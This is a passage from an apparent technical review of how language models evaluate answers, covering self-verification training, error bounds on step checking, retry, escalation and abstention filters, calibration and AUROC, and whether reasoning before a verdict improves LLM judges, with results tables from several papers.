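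Resampling rules out feedback as an explanation, but the verifier may have learned from the reference solutions how to solve such problems. It could then reject answers that differ from its own. Wu and Raghunathan removed mathematics test problems that closely resembled training problems, but describe no such filter for science. Oddly, Qwen3-235B did no better than Qwen3-32B on the science questions. Some of these questions may depend on conventions that a verifier could learn from reference solutions.

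Wu and Raghunathan partly address this concern in another experiment, where they trained a generator inside the loop. Before this training, its first answers scored 23.7%. Training with its own untrained verdicts and feedback, and no reference solutions, raised this to 29.8%, and to 39.4% after 20 rounds. With the trained verifier, the scores were 31.2% and 43.3%. Most of the improvement in first answers therefore needed no reference solutions, although training still rewarded correct final answers. These runs do not explain the science result, because the generator stayed fixed in that experiment.

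They also trained smaller verifiers for the 8B generator. On the Hard mathematics problems, a trained 4B verifier reached 26.4%, close to the trained 8B verifier's 27.4%. A trained 1.7B verifier reached 21.7%, about the same as the untrained 8B verifier. These results show that training can improve an evaluator that is smaller than the generator, although using a smaller model to evaluate the generator is no longer self-evaluation.

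### Training one model to solve and to verify

When the same model writes and judges answers, training it to judge can also change how it solves problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on mathematics to train two versions of Qwen2.5 at each of three sizes. They rewarded one version only for correct solutions and the other only for correctly judging its own solutions, half of which were right and half wrong. The table shows how accurately the trained models judged solutions written by a DeepSeek model.

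| Model | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not bring a corresponding improvement in verification. The results for the two smaller models support this, but training the 7B model to solve problems improved its verification by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training to verify.

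The models trained only to verify also solved about as many problems as those trained to solve. Averaged over six benchmarks, they scored 21.7% against 20.2% at 1.5B, 29.5% against 28.5% at 3B, and 38.4% against 38.9% at 7B. Their solutions were shorter, and the 7B model used about a quarter as many tokens. An overall rise in accuracy after verification training could therefore come from better first answers, even if the model's verdicts contribute nothing at inference.

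An experimenter can separate these effects by comparing one trained model's results with and without its verdicts. Chen and colleagues did this with a 1.5B model by adding its verdicts to a majority vote over the same samples.

| Training | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −3.6 |
| To solve | 0.0 | −1.2 | +0.2 | −2.2 |
| To verify | +3.4 | +1.2 | +1.4 | 0.0 |

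The figures are changes in percentage points from the vote alone. Only the model trained to verify gained overall from its own verdicts, as the causal claim predicts. But the gains are small, at one question out of 30 on AIME 2025 and six out of 500 on MATH-500. Chen and colleagues report no significance test for them.

### A bound on verification errors

In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025), Yu, Xia and colleagues studied verification in much smaller models, where they could measure every error. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning.) They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind LLMs, to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. The models had 1, 4 or 16 million parameters and used no natural language. They labeled each step right or wrong before moving on. When they labeled a step wrong, they discarded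 it and tried again from the same point.

Their theorem concerns two error rates. Let e₋ be the share of right steps that the model rejects and e₊ the share of wrong steps that it accepts. With unlimited independent retries, checking improves accuracy if and only if

e₋ + e₊ < 1.

Since e₋ is 1 − t and e₊ is f, this only requires t > f, meaning that the verifier does better than chance. The retry formula gives a positive gain under the same condition.

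Small improvements at each step can greatly improve accuracy over a whole problem. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 0.8, then checks it, rejecting 30% of right steps and accepting 20% of wrong ones. An accepted step is then right with probability 0.56/(0.56 + 0.04), or about 0.93. If the model retries rejected steps, its accuracy on a ten-step problem rises from about 11% (0.8^10) to about 50% (0.93^10), and a successful solution takes an average of 16.7 attempted steps instead of 10.

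The experiments show that the bound can fail when its assumptions don't hold. The table gives results for multiplication problems in which the larger number has six to eight digits. The models had learned to give each step a single label, right or wrong.

| Parameters | Accuracy per step | Right steps rejected | Wrong steps accepted | Accuracy without checking | Accuracy with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
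| 16 million | 79.6% | 13.9% | 1.4% | 65.2% | 76.7% |
| 4 million | 77.6% | 23.6% | 2.4% | 56.9% | 62.2% |
| 1 million | 81.2% | 37.6% | 3.8% | 52.7% | 44.6% |

For the smallest model, the two error rates add up to only 0.41, but checking lowered its accuracy by 8.1 points. One likely reason is that its retries were worse than its first attempts. The models generated their first attempt at each multiplication step at temperature 0 and their retries at temperature 1, so the retries were more random. Retried steps are also more likely to be hard for the model. When retries are worse, rejecting a correct step does more harm than the theorem assumes. Frequent rejections of correct steps also use up the limited retry budget.

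Yu and colleagues derive a stricter condition for the case where retries get worse. If μ is the accuracy of the first attempt at a step, checking is sure to help when

e₋/(k(1 − μ)) + e₊ < 1,

where e₋ refers to the first attempt and e₊ is its highest value over all attempts. The factor k measures how quickly the chance of producing and accepting a right step falls from one attempt to the next. Even if it does not fall at all (k = 1), the measured rates give 0.7 for the largest model, 1.1 for the middle one and 2.0 for the smallest. Only the largest model can meet the condition. The middle one still gained, which is possible because the condition guarantees an improvement but is not necessary for one.

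Across the three models, the gain from checking was smaller for those that rejected more correct steps, though accuracy per step was similar. This makes general competence a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because the models also differed in size.

In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues set the error rates of the verdicts. They let the 4-million-parameter model skip verification, replaced any verdicts it produced with correct ones to which they had added random errors, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. When the verdicts rejected 10% of right steps, the model learned to verify 59.8% of its steps. When they rejected 40%, it stopped verifying altogether. The verdicts accepted 10% of wrong steps in both cases. The experiment shows that verdict quality can determine how much a model learns to reflect, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

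Ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the models' own verdicts, did not reliably improve those verdicts. In 25 cases, the share of correct steps that the models rejected fell by more than 5 points, but in 20 of these the share of wrong steps that they accepted rose, so the models had mostly become more willing to accept any step.

### Comparing models of different ability

The generation-verification gap is how much a model improves when it filters its answers using its own verdicts. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that this gap was zero or negative for small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B under nearly all verification methods. With some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found a similar threshold for models that improve through their own feedback. A 1B model often changed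 right answers to wrong ones, while models of 12B or more came closer to the results of training with true answers.

In newer models, however, Lu and colleagues found that more accurate solvers did not gain more from checking their own answers. In two Qwen families, training for reasoning lowered that gain but increased the gain from checking other model families' answers.

Such comparisons are hard to interpret because the factor a(1 − a) in the retry formula changes with the model's accuracy, even if its verdicts stay the same.

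| Initial accuracy a | True-accept rate t | False-accept rate f | t − f | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4.8 |
| 60% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 7.2 |
| 95% | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 2.8 |

The model with 60% accuracy gains 1.5 times as much as the one with 20%, though its verdicts are no better. The model with 95% accuracy has by far the best verdicts but gains the least, because it has few errors left to repair. A study that compares models should therefore report a, t and f separately. It should also have every model judge the same answers, so that any differences in the verdicts come from the models.

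## Testing filters that accept, retry, escalate or abstain

A self-evaluation filter leaves the answers it accepts unchanged, so its effect depends on what the pipeline does with the rest. Accuracy on the accepted answers can rise even if no answer is corrected.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. A filter keeps 90% of the right answers (630) and 50% of the wrong ones (150). Of the 780 answers it keeps, 80.8% are right, up from 70%. But the filter doesn't correct any answers, and it withholds 70 right ones along with 150 wrong ones, so users receive 630 right answers instead of 700.

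The pipeline could also retry the 220 doubtful questions or escalate them to a stronger model. The table uses assumed accuracies of 70% for a retry and 90% for the stronger model, regardless of which questions they receive.

| What happens to the 220 doubtful answers | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them (no filter) | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| Withhold them | 630 | 150 | 220 |
| Retry once | 784 | 216 | 0 |
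| Escalate them | 828 | 172 | 0 |
| Escalate 220 random questions instead | 744 | 256 | 0 |

The retry adds 84 right answers, which matches the retry formula. Escalation adds 128. Sending 220 random questions to the stronger model would add 44, so the filter's choice of questions accounts for the other 84. In practice, questions that the first model rates as doubtful tend to be harder for the stronger model too, which reduces the gain. Escalating all 1,000 questions would give 900 right answers, so the filter's only benefit here is to save money or time.

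### Coverage, AUROC and calibration

Coverage is the share of questions for which the pipeline keeps an answer, 78% in the example. Accuracy on the kept answers means little without coverage, because a filter can usually raise that accuracy by keeping fewer answers.

Many filters compare a confidence score with a threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score that ranks answers no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks them perfectly has an AUROC of 1. For a plain accept-or-reject verdict, AUROC equals (1 + t − f)/2, where t and f are the true-accept and false-accept rates. The filter above therefore has an AUROC of 0.70.

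A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. A confidence score can be well calibrated but have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If a model got 70% of its answers right and gave every answer 70% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated with an AUROC of 0.5. If it instead gave every right answer 99% confidence and every wrong one 98%, its AUROC would be 1 but it would be poorly calibrated.

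Confidence scores need to be calibrated when a developer calculates the threshold from costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs $10 and a human review, which always finds the right answer, costs $1. Review is then worth the money whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%. If answers with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, they go through without review, which saves $1 per answer but has an expected loss of $2. A developer who instead sets the threshold on labelled examples only needs scores that rank answers well by how likely they are to be right.

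A confidence score that ranks answers well may still be useless for retries. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of solving each of 500 easy questions and a 45% chance of solving each of 500 hard ones, and its confidence reflects only whether the question is easy. The AUROC is 0.80. Withholding answers to the hard questions raises accuracy on the rest from 70% to 95%. But retrying the hard questions gains nothing on average, because a new attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. To help with retries, the score has to distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question.

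| Filter | What its confidence has to identify | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Answers that are likely to be wrong | Coverage, error on kept answers, right answers delivered |
| Retry | Attempts that are worse than another attempt would be | True-accept and false-accept rates, repairs and breakages |
| Escalate | Questions on which the stronger model would do better | Final accuracy and cost, compared with random escalation |

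The gates that decide when to revise need the same information as a retry filter, plus some indication of whether the revision will help.

### A self-check against scores that cost nothing

A self-check requires another model call, so to be worthwhile it should beat the confidence scores already available from the first call. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) makes this comparison with five open-weight models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. It uses multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

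The model picks the option with the highest average log-probability per token. A self-check then prompts the model to judge whether this answer is correct, and its confidence is the probability of "True" relative to "False". Phalod compares this confidence with two likelihood scores that need no second prompt, one based on the average log-probability per token and the other on the total. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

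| Benchmark and confidence score | AUROC | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, average likelihood | 0.555 | 36.9% | 36.2% |
| ARC, total likelihood | 0.753 | 23.5% | 14.8% |
| ARC, self-check | 0.886 | 27.1% | 12.1% |
| TruthfulQA, average likelihood | 0.593 | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| TruthfulQA, total likelihood | 0.742 | 37.5% | 25.7% |
| TruthfulQA, self-check | 0.667 | 39.5% | 35.1% |

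Total likelihood is a much stronger baseline than average likelihood. It beat the self-check on every measure on TruthfulQA, and on ARC it had a lower error at 80% coverage, although its AUROC was also lower than the self-check's. Compared with average likelihood alone, the self-check looks excellent on ARC and moderately useful on TruthfulQA.

The ARC result partly reflects better answers, because the total-likelihood method also uses its score to choose among the options, while the self-check judges answers chosen by average likelihood. At 80% coverage, the total-likelihood method answered 61% of all the questions correctly, compared with 60% for average likelihood at full coverage. Running the self-check on the total-likelihood answers would be a fairer test.

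Other models did worse. TinyLlama's self-check had an AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA, so it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model's self-check scored 0.463 on ARC, but this is weak evidence about reasoning models because the test gave the model no room to reason and its accuracy was only 27.8%, close to guessing.

Qwen2.5-7B's results on ARC also show why ranking and calibration need separate tests. Using the self-check instead of average likelihood raised AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886, but it also raised calibration error from 0.166 to 0.239. A developer could use the self-check's confidence score to choose which answers to withhold, but the score is not a reliable estimate of the probability that an answer is right.

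### Check-and-retry on 30 problems

*Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested a retry filter with Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. After answering, the model judged without further reasoning whether its answer was correct. If it rejected the answer, it tried again, either from scratch or with the rejected answer and negative feedback in the prompt. In a third version, it wrote a critique and revised its answer.

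| Method | Right with 2,000 thinking tokens per attempt | Right with 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 14 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Check, then retry from scratch | 18 | 20 |
| Check, then retry with the rejected answer | 19 | 19 |
| Check, then critique and revise | 14 | 12 |

A single attempt with its budget doubled to match a retry solved 14 problems at 4,000 tokens and 17 at 8,000, which reduces the lead of retrying from scratch to four and three problems. Differences this small could easily be noise. The single-attempt score also rose and fell as the budget grew, from 19 problems at 6,000 tokens to 16 at 10,000 and 20 at 12,000. The budgets don't give actual token use either, because they are minimums that the system enforces by inserting "Wait" when the model stops too early.

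The gain from starting again is also odd because the model ran at temperature 0, so the same prompt should mostly produce the same answer. Iacobacci and colleagues call this result curious. They do not report how many answers the model rejected, except to say that in the critique version it accepted most of its first answers. Without those counts, the higher scores are little evidence that the check identified wrong answers.

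### Rejecting steps before the answer is finished

A filter can act before a bad step affects the rest of a solution. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model generates a step of up to 2,048 tokens and then scores it. If the score is too low, the system discards the step and samples another from the same point. It allows at most eight attempts at each point and 12 rejections per problem.

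The model that writes the steps stays unchanged, and the system scores them by switching on an adapter, a small set of extra weights in the same model. Xiong and colleagues trained the adapter on mathematics problems with known answers. From each point in a solution, they had the model finish several times and counted how often it reached the right answer. They labelled a step as bad if it was the first to bring this success rate clearly more than 30% below its starting value. They left later steps unlabelled because their low success rates may only reflect the earlier mistake. They then trained the filter further, rewarding decisions that led to correct final answers.

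The table shows average accuracy over five sets of contest problems, 293 in all. The random control rejects steps regardless of their quality.

| Generator | Single pass | Random rejection | Trained filter | Filter's tokens (single pass = 1) | Vote over eight solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 54.5% | 64.6% | 1.21 | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 20.9% | 30.5% | 1.40 | 30.2% |
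| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 60.3% | 66.8% | 1.28 | 70.6% |

The filter gained 5.4 to 10.1 points over a single pass, a much larger gain per token than in most tests of self-evaluation. A majority vote needs at least three solutions to have any effect, and the vote over eight solutions used seven to eight times as many tokens as a single pass. But training the filter took about 200 hours per model on a multi-GPU server.

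The random control suggests that resampling alone explains none of the gain for two of the generators, though it may explain about a third for gpt-oss-20b. But the control's scores on the two 100-problem sets are all multiples of 1/30, so it probably ran on only 30 problems from each. On the other three contests, the trained filter led random rejection by 6 to 14 points. Every single-pass score also corresponds to a whole number of problems, which suggests one run, although the paper describes the scores as averages over three. The exact gains are therefore less certain than the advantage over random rejection.

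Xiong and colleagues also distinguish recognising hard questions from recognising bad attempts. They measure AUROC both across all steps and among alternative steps from the same point, and find that a verifier can do well on the first measure but poorly on the second. When they removed the part of training that compares alternatives from the same point, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 58.5%. The gain also disappeared when steps were 512 tokens or shorter.

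### Escalating doubtful verdicts to a stronger judge

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests escalation in LLM judges using JEV, a commercial service from TypeSafe AI. JEV returns a verdict and a probability for each possible verdict, but no written reasoning. The probability of the chosen verdict serves as its confidence, so there is no second review. If it is below a threshold, the pair goes to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which judges it without seeing JEV's verdict.

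Li and colleagues fixed a threshold of 0.9 before testing it on 1,610 pairs from RewardBench, which mostly covers ordinary preferences, and JudgeBench, which tests harder questions of correctness. JEV judged each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. In a later live test on 570 new pairs, the researchers used 100 labelled examples to choose a separate threshold for each of two datasets.

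| Test pairs | JEV alone | JEV with escalation | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Both (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 32% | 41% |
| Live test (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The combined result depends heavily on RewardBench, which supplies 83% of the pairs. On the harder datasets, most verdicts came from GPT-6 and the saving was much smaller.

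Another analysis separates the filter's contribution from GPT-6's. Over 4,850 judgments, JEV alone was right about 88.5% of the time. Escalating the items on which JEV had low confidence to GPT-6 raised accuracy to 90.2%, while escalating random items at the same total cost raised it to 89.0%. Access to GPT-6 therefore accounts for about 0.5 points of the gain and the choice of items for another 1.2. GPT-6 was right on only 75.0% of the escalated items, against 94.4% of the others, so JEV's confidence partly reflects how hard an item is for both judges.

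JEV's small lead over GPT-6 on RewardBench may not be real. A team member who could not see the labels or the judges' verdicts reviewed the 29 disagreements between JEV and GPT-6 in a sample of 400 pairs. This reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 17, with JEV on 5 and with neither on 7. The two judges had been level under the benchmark's labels, so those labels probably favour JEV slightly.

JEV's confidence worked less well when the worse answer was written more elaborately, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.84 when the two answers had the same style. When JEV had to detect false statements in general responses without a reference, AUROC was 0.50, so no threshold could make that filter useful. JEV's average confidence on this task was 0.91, but it was right only 53.5% of the time.

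A threshold chosen for one stronger judge may also fail for another. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, the same selection procedure chose a threshold of 0.7, and escalation scored 4.8 points below GPT-5.6 alone on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the threshold came from JudgeBench. GPT-5.6 was slightly more accurate overall than GPT-6 and cost half as much, so savings measured against GPT-6 overstate what a developer would save compared with using the best single judge.

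Li and colleagues work at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI, which makes GPT-6, gave them API credits for the research. They list no support from TypeSafe AI in their acknowledgments.

### Limiting the error rate of accepted verdicts

Some users need a limit on errors more than they need a verdict on every answer. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) set such a limit in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* for judges that check factual answers without a reference. The judge first evaluates an answer using only what it learned in training. If it is uncertain, the system searches the web and the judge tries again with the results. If it is still uncertain, it abstains. The system calculates uncertainty from the probabilities of "True" and "False", and each stage has its own threshold.

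Badshah and colleagues use labelled examples to choose the thresholds. For each pair of thresholds, they count the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, then calculate an upper bound on the true error rate that holds with 95% confidence. They choose the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping this bound below the chosen limit. With no errors, a 20% limit requires at least 14 accepted examples and a 5% limit at least 59. Every error raises the number required, which is one reason strict limits often left almost no coverage.

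The 95% guarantee applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. It does not cover a pair chosen as the best of many, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for the number of pairs. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average error rate stayed at or below the limit in every configuration, but this does not show that at least 95% of the splits met the limit. The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the labelled ones, and a change of judge, task or answering model requires new thresholds. In the main experiments, a language model produced the labels by comparing each answer with a reference.

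Web search greatly increased coverage. The table shows results for answers written by Qwen3-8B, with a 20% error limit. The accuracy columns show the judge's accuracy before any filtering.

| Judge and benchmark | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with search | Coverage without search | Coverage with search when uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PopQA | 47% | 84% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 54% | 79% | 7% | 82% |
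| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 78% | 86% | 87% | 100% |

On PopQA, the judge with search was wrong only 16% of the time, already below the limit. The system could accept every verdict, so the rise in coverage from 4% to 100% is weak evidence about whether the judge can recognise its errors.

On Natural Questions, the filter excluded some errors but also some right verdicts, as in the 1,000-answer example. If the judge had searched every time and never abstained, 79 of every 100 verdicts would have been right and 21 wrong. With the filter, it returned verdicts on 82 of every 100 cases, of which about 67 were right and 15 wrong. The first threshold also avoids unnecessary searches. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B settled about 45% of cases without searching.

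### Reading confidence from inside the judge

A judge's internal activations may contain useful information that its stated verdict leaves out. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) trains a probe, a small classifier that uses these activations to predict which answer humans prefer. The judges are open-weight models from 21 families, and training the probe does not change them.

The largest gains came from the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better on the surface is the worse one. Even with verdicts averaged over both answer orders, 50 judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time on average, compared with 84.6% for the probe. For abstention, Mukherjee and Sitaram compare the probe's confidence with the verdict margin, which is the strength of the judge's own preference for one answer over the other. They summarise performance across all levels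 of coverage in a single score. The verdict margin scored 0.431, worse than chance, and the probe's confidence scored 0.39 higher. Because the probe was right much more often than the judges, some of that improvement may come from better preferences rather than better recognition of errors.

The probe's accuracy may also depend partly on how the benchmark was built. A classifier given only the lengths of the two answers reached about 80% on LLMBar. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%, still well above the 50.7% from a control with shuffled labels. The activations therefore contain information about quality beyond those features, but considerably less than the headline accuracy suggests.

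On benchmarks where length does not predict the preferred answer, the probe's advantage disappeared in both accuracy and abstention. On JudgeBench, for example, the probe agreed with the labels 54.0% of the time and the order-averaged verdict 54.5%. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest measuring how well length alone predicts the labels before training a probe, and found probes worthwhile when this accuracy was at least about 75%. Both the check and the probe need human labels from the same kind of task. When Mukherjee and Sitaram applied a probe trained on other judges to a new judge without any of its labels, agreement rose by 8 points on LLMBar but fell by 1 point on JudgeBench and by 3 on RewardBench 2.

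## Testing whether reasoning before the verdict improves a judge

The filters in the previous section act after the judge reaches a verdict. A developer can also have the judge reason first, to make more of its verdicts correct. Most of this reasoning is about other models' answers, so it is not self-evaluation, though the judge may also check its own tentative verdict.

### Pairs with a known better answer

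The usual test gives the judge a prompt and two answers, one of which the benchmark labels as better. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the labelled answer, so guessing scores 50%. Researchers often run each pair in both orders, as Zheng and colleagues did. If a judge is right in both orders on 60 of 100 pairs, in one order on 30 and in neither on 10, its accuracy is 75% averaged over the two orders, but 60% if a pair counts only when both verdicts are right. Its consistency, the share of pairs on which it picks the same answer in both orders, is 70%, because this includes the 10 pairs it gets wrong twice.

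Three benchmarks of this kind are widely used. The table shows their contents as used in *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | Examples | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 | Coding 33%, chat 27%, safety 25%, mathematics 15% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,763 | Staying on topic 28%, factual accuracy 27%, safety 26%, mathematics 10%, precise instructions 9% |
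| JudgeBench | 620 | College-level knowledge 50%, reasoning 24%, mathematics 15%, coding 12% |

RewardBench 2 originally has four answers per prompt, one of them right, so guessing scores 25%. Zhang and colleagues treat it as pairs.

JudgeBench counts the answer with the correct result as the better one, while other benchmarks use the answer that people preferred, which can be wrong. In the gift-bag problem, someone who doesn't redo the arithmetic may prefer a friendly, well-organised solution that ends in $18 to a terse one that ends in the correct $24. A judge that makes the same choice gets credit on a preference benchmark but not on JudgeBench.

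People also disagree with each other about some pairs of answers, and a judge cannot agree with all of them on those pairs, however well it reasons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement rates between annotators of 63% and 66% in two well-known preference datasets. In the paper's own study, different people judged the same pair with the answers shown in opposite orders. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 33.2% when both answers came from the same model.

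### One model with its reasoning switched on and off

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one confounds reasoning with size, training data and general ability. Some models avoid most of this problem because their reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing their weights. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared the two modes in three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench. They kept the prompt content the same and ran every pair in both orders. The sampling settings differed slightly, following Qwen's recommendations for each mode.

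The table shows accuracy with reasoning off and then on. The last column is the compute used with reasoning on, relative to the same model with it off.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 64.0% → 83.0% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 47.8% → 48.1% | 51.5% → 70.3% | 51.9% → 62.0% | 2.2 |
| 1.7B | 86.5% → 93.0% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 65.8% → 86.9% | 67.6% → 77.9% | 1.8 |
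| 4B | 95.1% → 96.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 77.1% → 96.1% | 79.1% → 89.7% | 1.8 |

Reasoning before the verdict raised all three models' scores by about 10 points on average across tasks. Jayarao and colleagues report that it took less than twice the compute, which is true for the two larger models but not for the smallest. The gains varied widely between tasks. Every model gained 19 to 21 points on the Reasoning pairs, which cover mathematics and code, while Safety scores hardly changed except for the 4B model.

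Some scores on Chat Hard are below 50% because most of its pairs come from LLMBar, where a judge that relies on appearances scores below chance. Reasoning largely fixed this at 4B but not at 0.6B, so a judge may need a certain level of ability before reasoning helps on such pairs.

Extra compute alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Combining three verdicts from the 4B model without reasoning used three times the compute and added 0.9 points. Putting seven worked examples in its prompt used about eight times the compute and added 4.5 points.

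Reasoning also made the 4B model less sensitive to answer order and padding. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, its consistency was 91.3% with reasoning and 83.4% without. When they had another model pad out the worse answer, the figures were 83.5% and 73.9%. In a multilingual version of RewardBench, reasoning raised the model's score from 75.6% to 84.5%.

### What the reasoning costs

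Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on all three benchmarks. Their judge writes a short explanation even when reasoning is turned off, so they compare long reasoning with short reasoning.

The largest gains again came on mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, reasoning helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. The possible benefit from choosing the better mode for each pair shrank as the models grew, because larger models were already more accurate without long reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues saw no such decline in the average gain for models up to 4B parameters.

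Zhang and colleagues looked at individual cases to see when reasoning helped. It helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps, made little difference when the better answer was obvious, and did harm when the judge brought in considerations the question did not call for. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each pattern is.

How many more tokens reasoning uses also depends on the task. On three other sets of preference pairs, Qwen3-4B used 3.4, 4.7 and 11.2 times as many tokens with reasoning on as with it off. The lowest ratio came from a safety dataset and the highest from a broad set of instructions.

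These ratios are much higher than the 1.8 that Jayarao and colleagues report for the same model, mainly because the two studies count different things. Zhang and colleagues count the tokens that the judge generates. Jayarao and colleagues' compute figures evidently also include reading the prompt, since adding examples to the prompt raised them so much. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 tokens, then writes either a 200-token explanation or 1,200 tokens of reasoning. Reasoning multiplies the tokens it generates by six, but multiplies the total it processes by only 1.8, from 1,200 to 2,200.

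A developer could save money by having the judge reason only where reasoning is likely to correct a wrong verdict. If reasoning costs five times as much as a short explanation, and the average budget per pair is three times the cost of a short explanation, the judge can reason about half the pairs. Choosing that half at random gives, on average, half the gain from reasoning about every pair. To choose better, Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a router, on about 40,000 labelled pairs. The router takes numerical representations of the prompt and both answers as input, and is trained to maximise accuracy within the budget.

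On pairs like those in its training data, the router matched or beat reasoning on every pair while using about half the compute. It also did better than random selection on the three benchmarks, so it mattered which pairs were selected for reasoning. Zhang and colleagues then tried a self-evaluation filter, in which Qwen3-4B itself classified each pair as needing reasoning or not. The filter saved almost no compute because the model classified nearly every pair as needing reasoning.

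### Judging one criterion at a time

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested larger judges on tasks with images. The judge compares two responses on one criterion, such as logical coherence or conciseness, and three human annotators supply the label. The benchmark has 1,000 such judgments on open-ended tasks and 425 on reasoning tasks.

| Judge | Open-ended, thinking off → on | Reasoning, thinking off → on |
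|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.1% → 61.0% | 62.0% → 65.9% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.4% → 65.1% | 71.4% → 69.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2% → 60.6% | 56.9% → 70.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.5% → 64.9% | 71.4% → 73.9% |

Thinking helped both 8B judges but had mixed effects on the larger ones. The two declines for InternVL3.5-38B are only about 3 judgments in 1,000 and 7 in 425, so they are weak evidence of harm. Only the InternVL rows compare one model in two modes. Qwen3-VL has separate thinking and non-thinking versions, so some of the 13.8-point difference at 8B may come from differences in their training.

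Even with thinking off, the judges are prompted to write a detailed justification before the verdict. The small gains may therefore mean that long reasoning adds little to a written justification, not that these judges do equally well with no reasoning.

### Consistency without an explanation

Feng and colleagues tested a standard prompt, which asked the judge to explain its decision before giving a verdict, against one that allowed only the verdict. Judges compared every pair among six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders. The answers came from six models of different ability in the easy set and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard set.

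Most judges became less consistent without the explanation. On the hard set, Qwen3-30B's consistency scores worsened by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, stayed steady or improved. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high also made its verdicts more consistent.

None of this establishes that the verdicts became more accurate. Contradictions reveal some errors, because if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong. But a judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, and it would be wrong about every pair if the shorter answers were better.

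Across 13 models, the less consistent judges also made more errors on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The correlation supports using consistency to compare models, but it does not show that removing the explanation makes any one model less accurate.

### Showing the judge the answerer's reasoning

A judge can also receive the answering model's reasoning. This adds to the judge's input without letting it reason for longer, and it can mislead the judge if the reasoning is persuasive but wrong.

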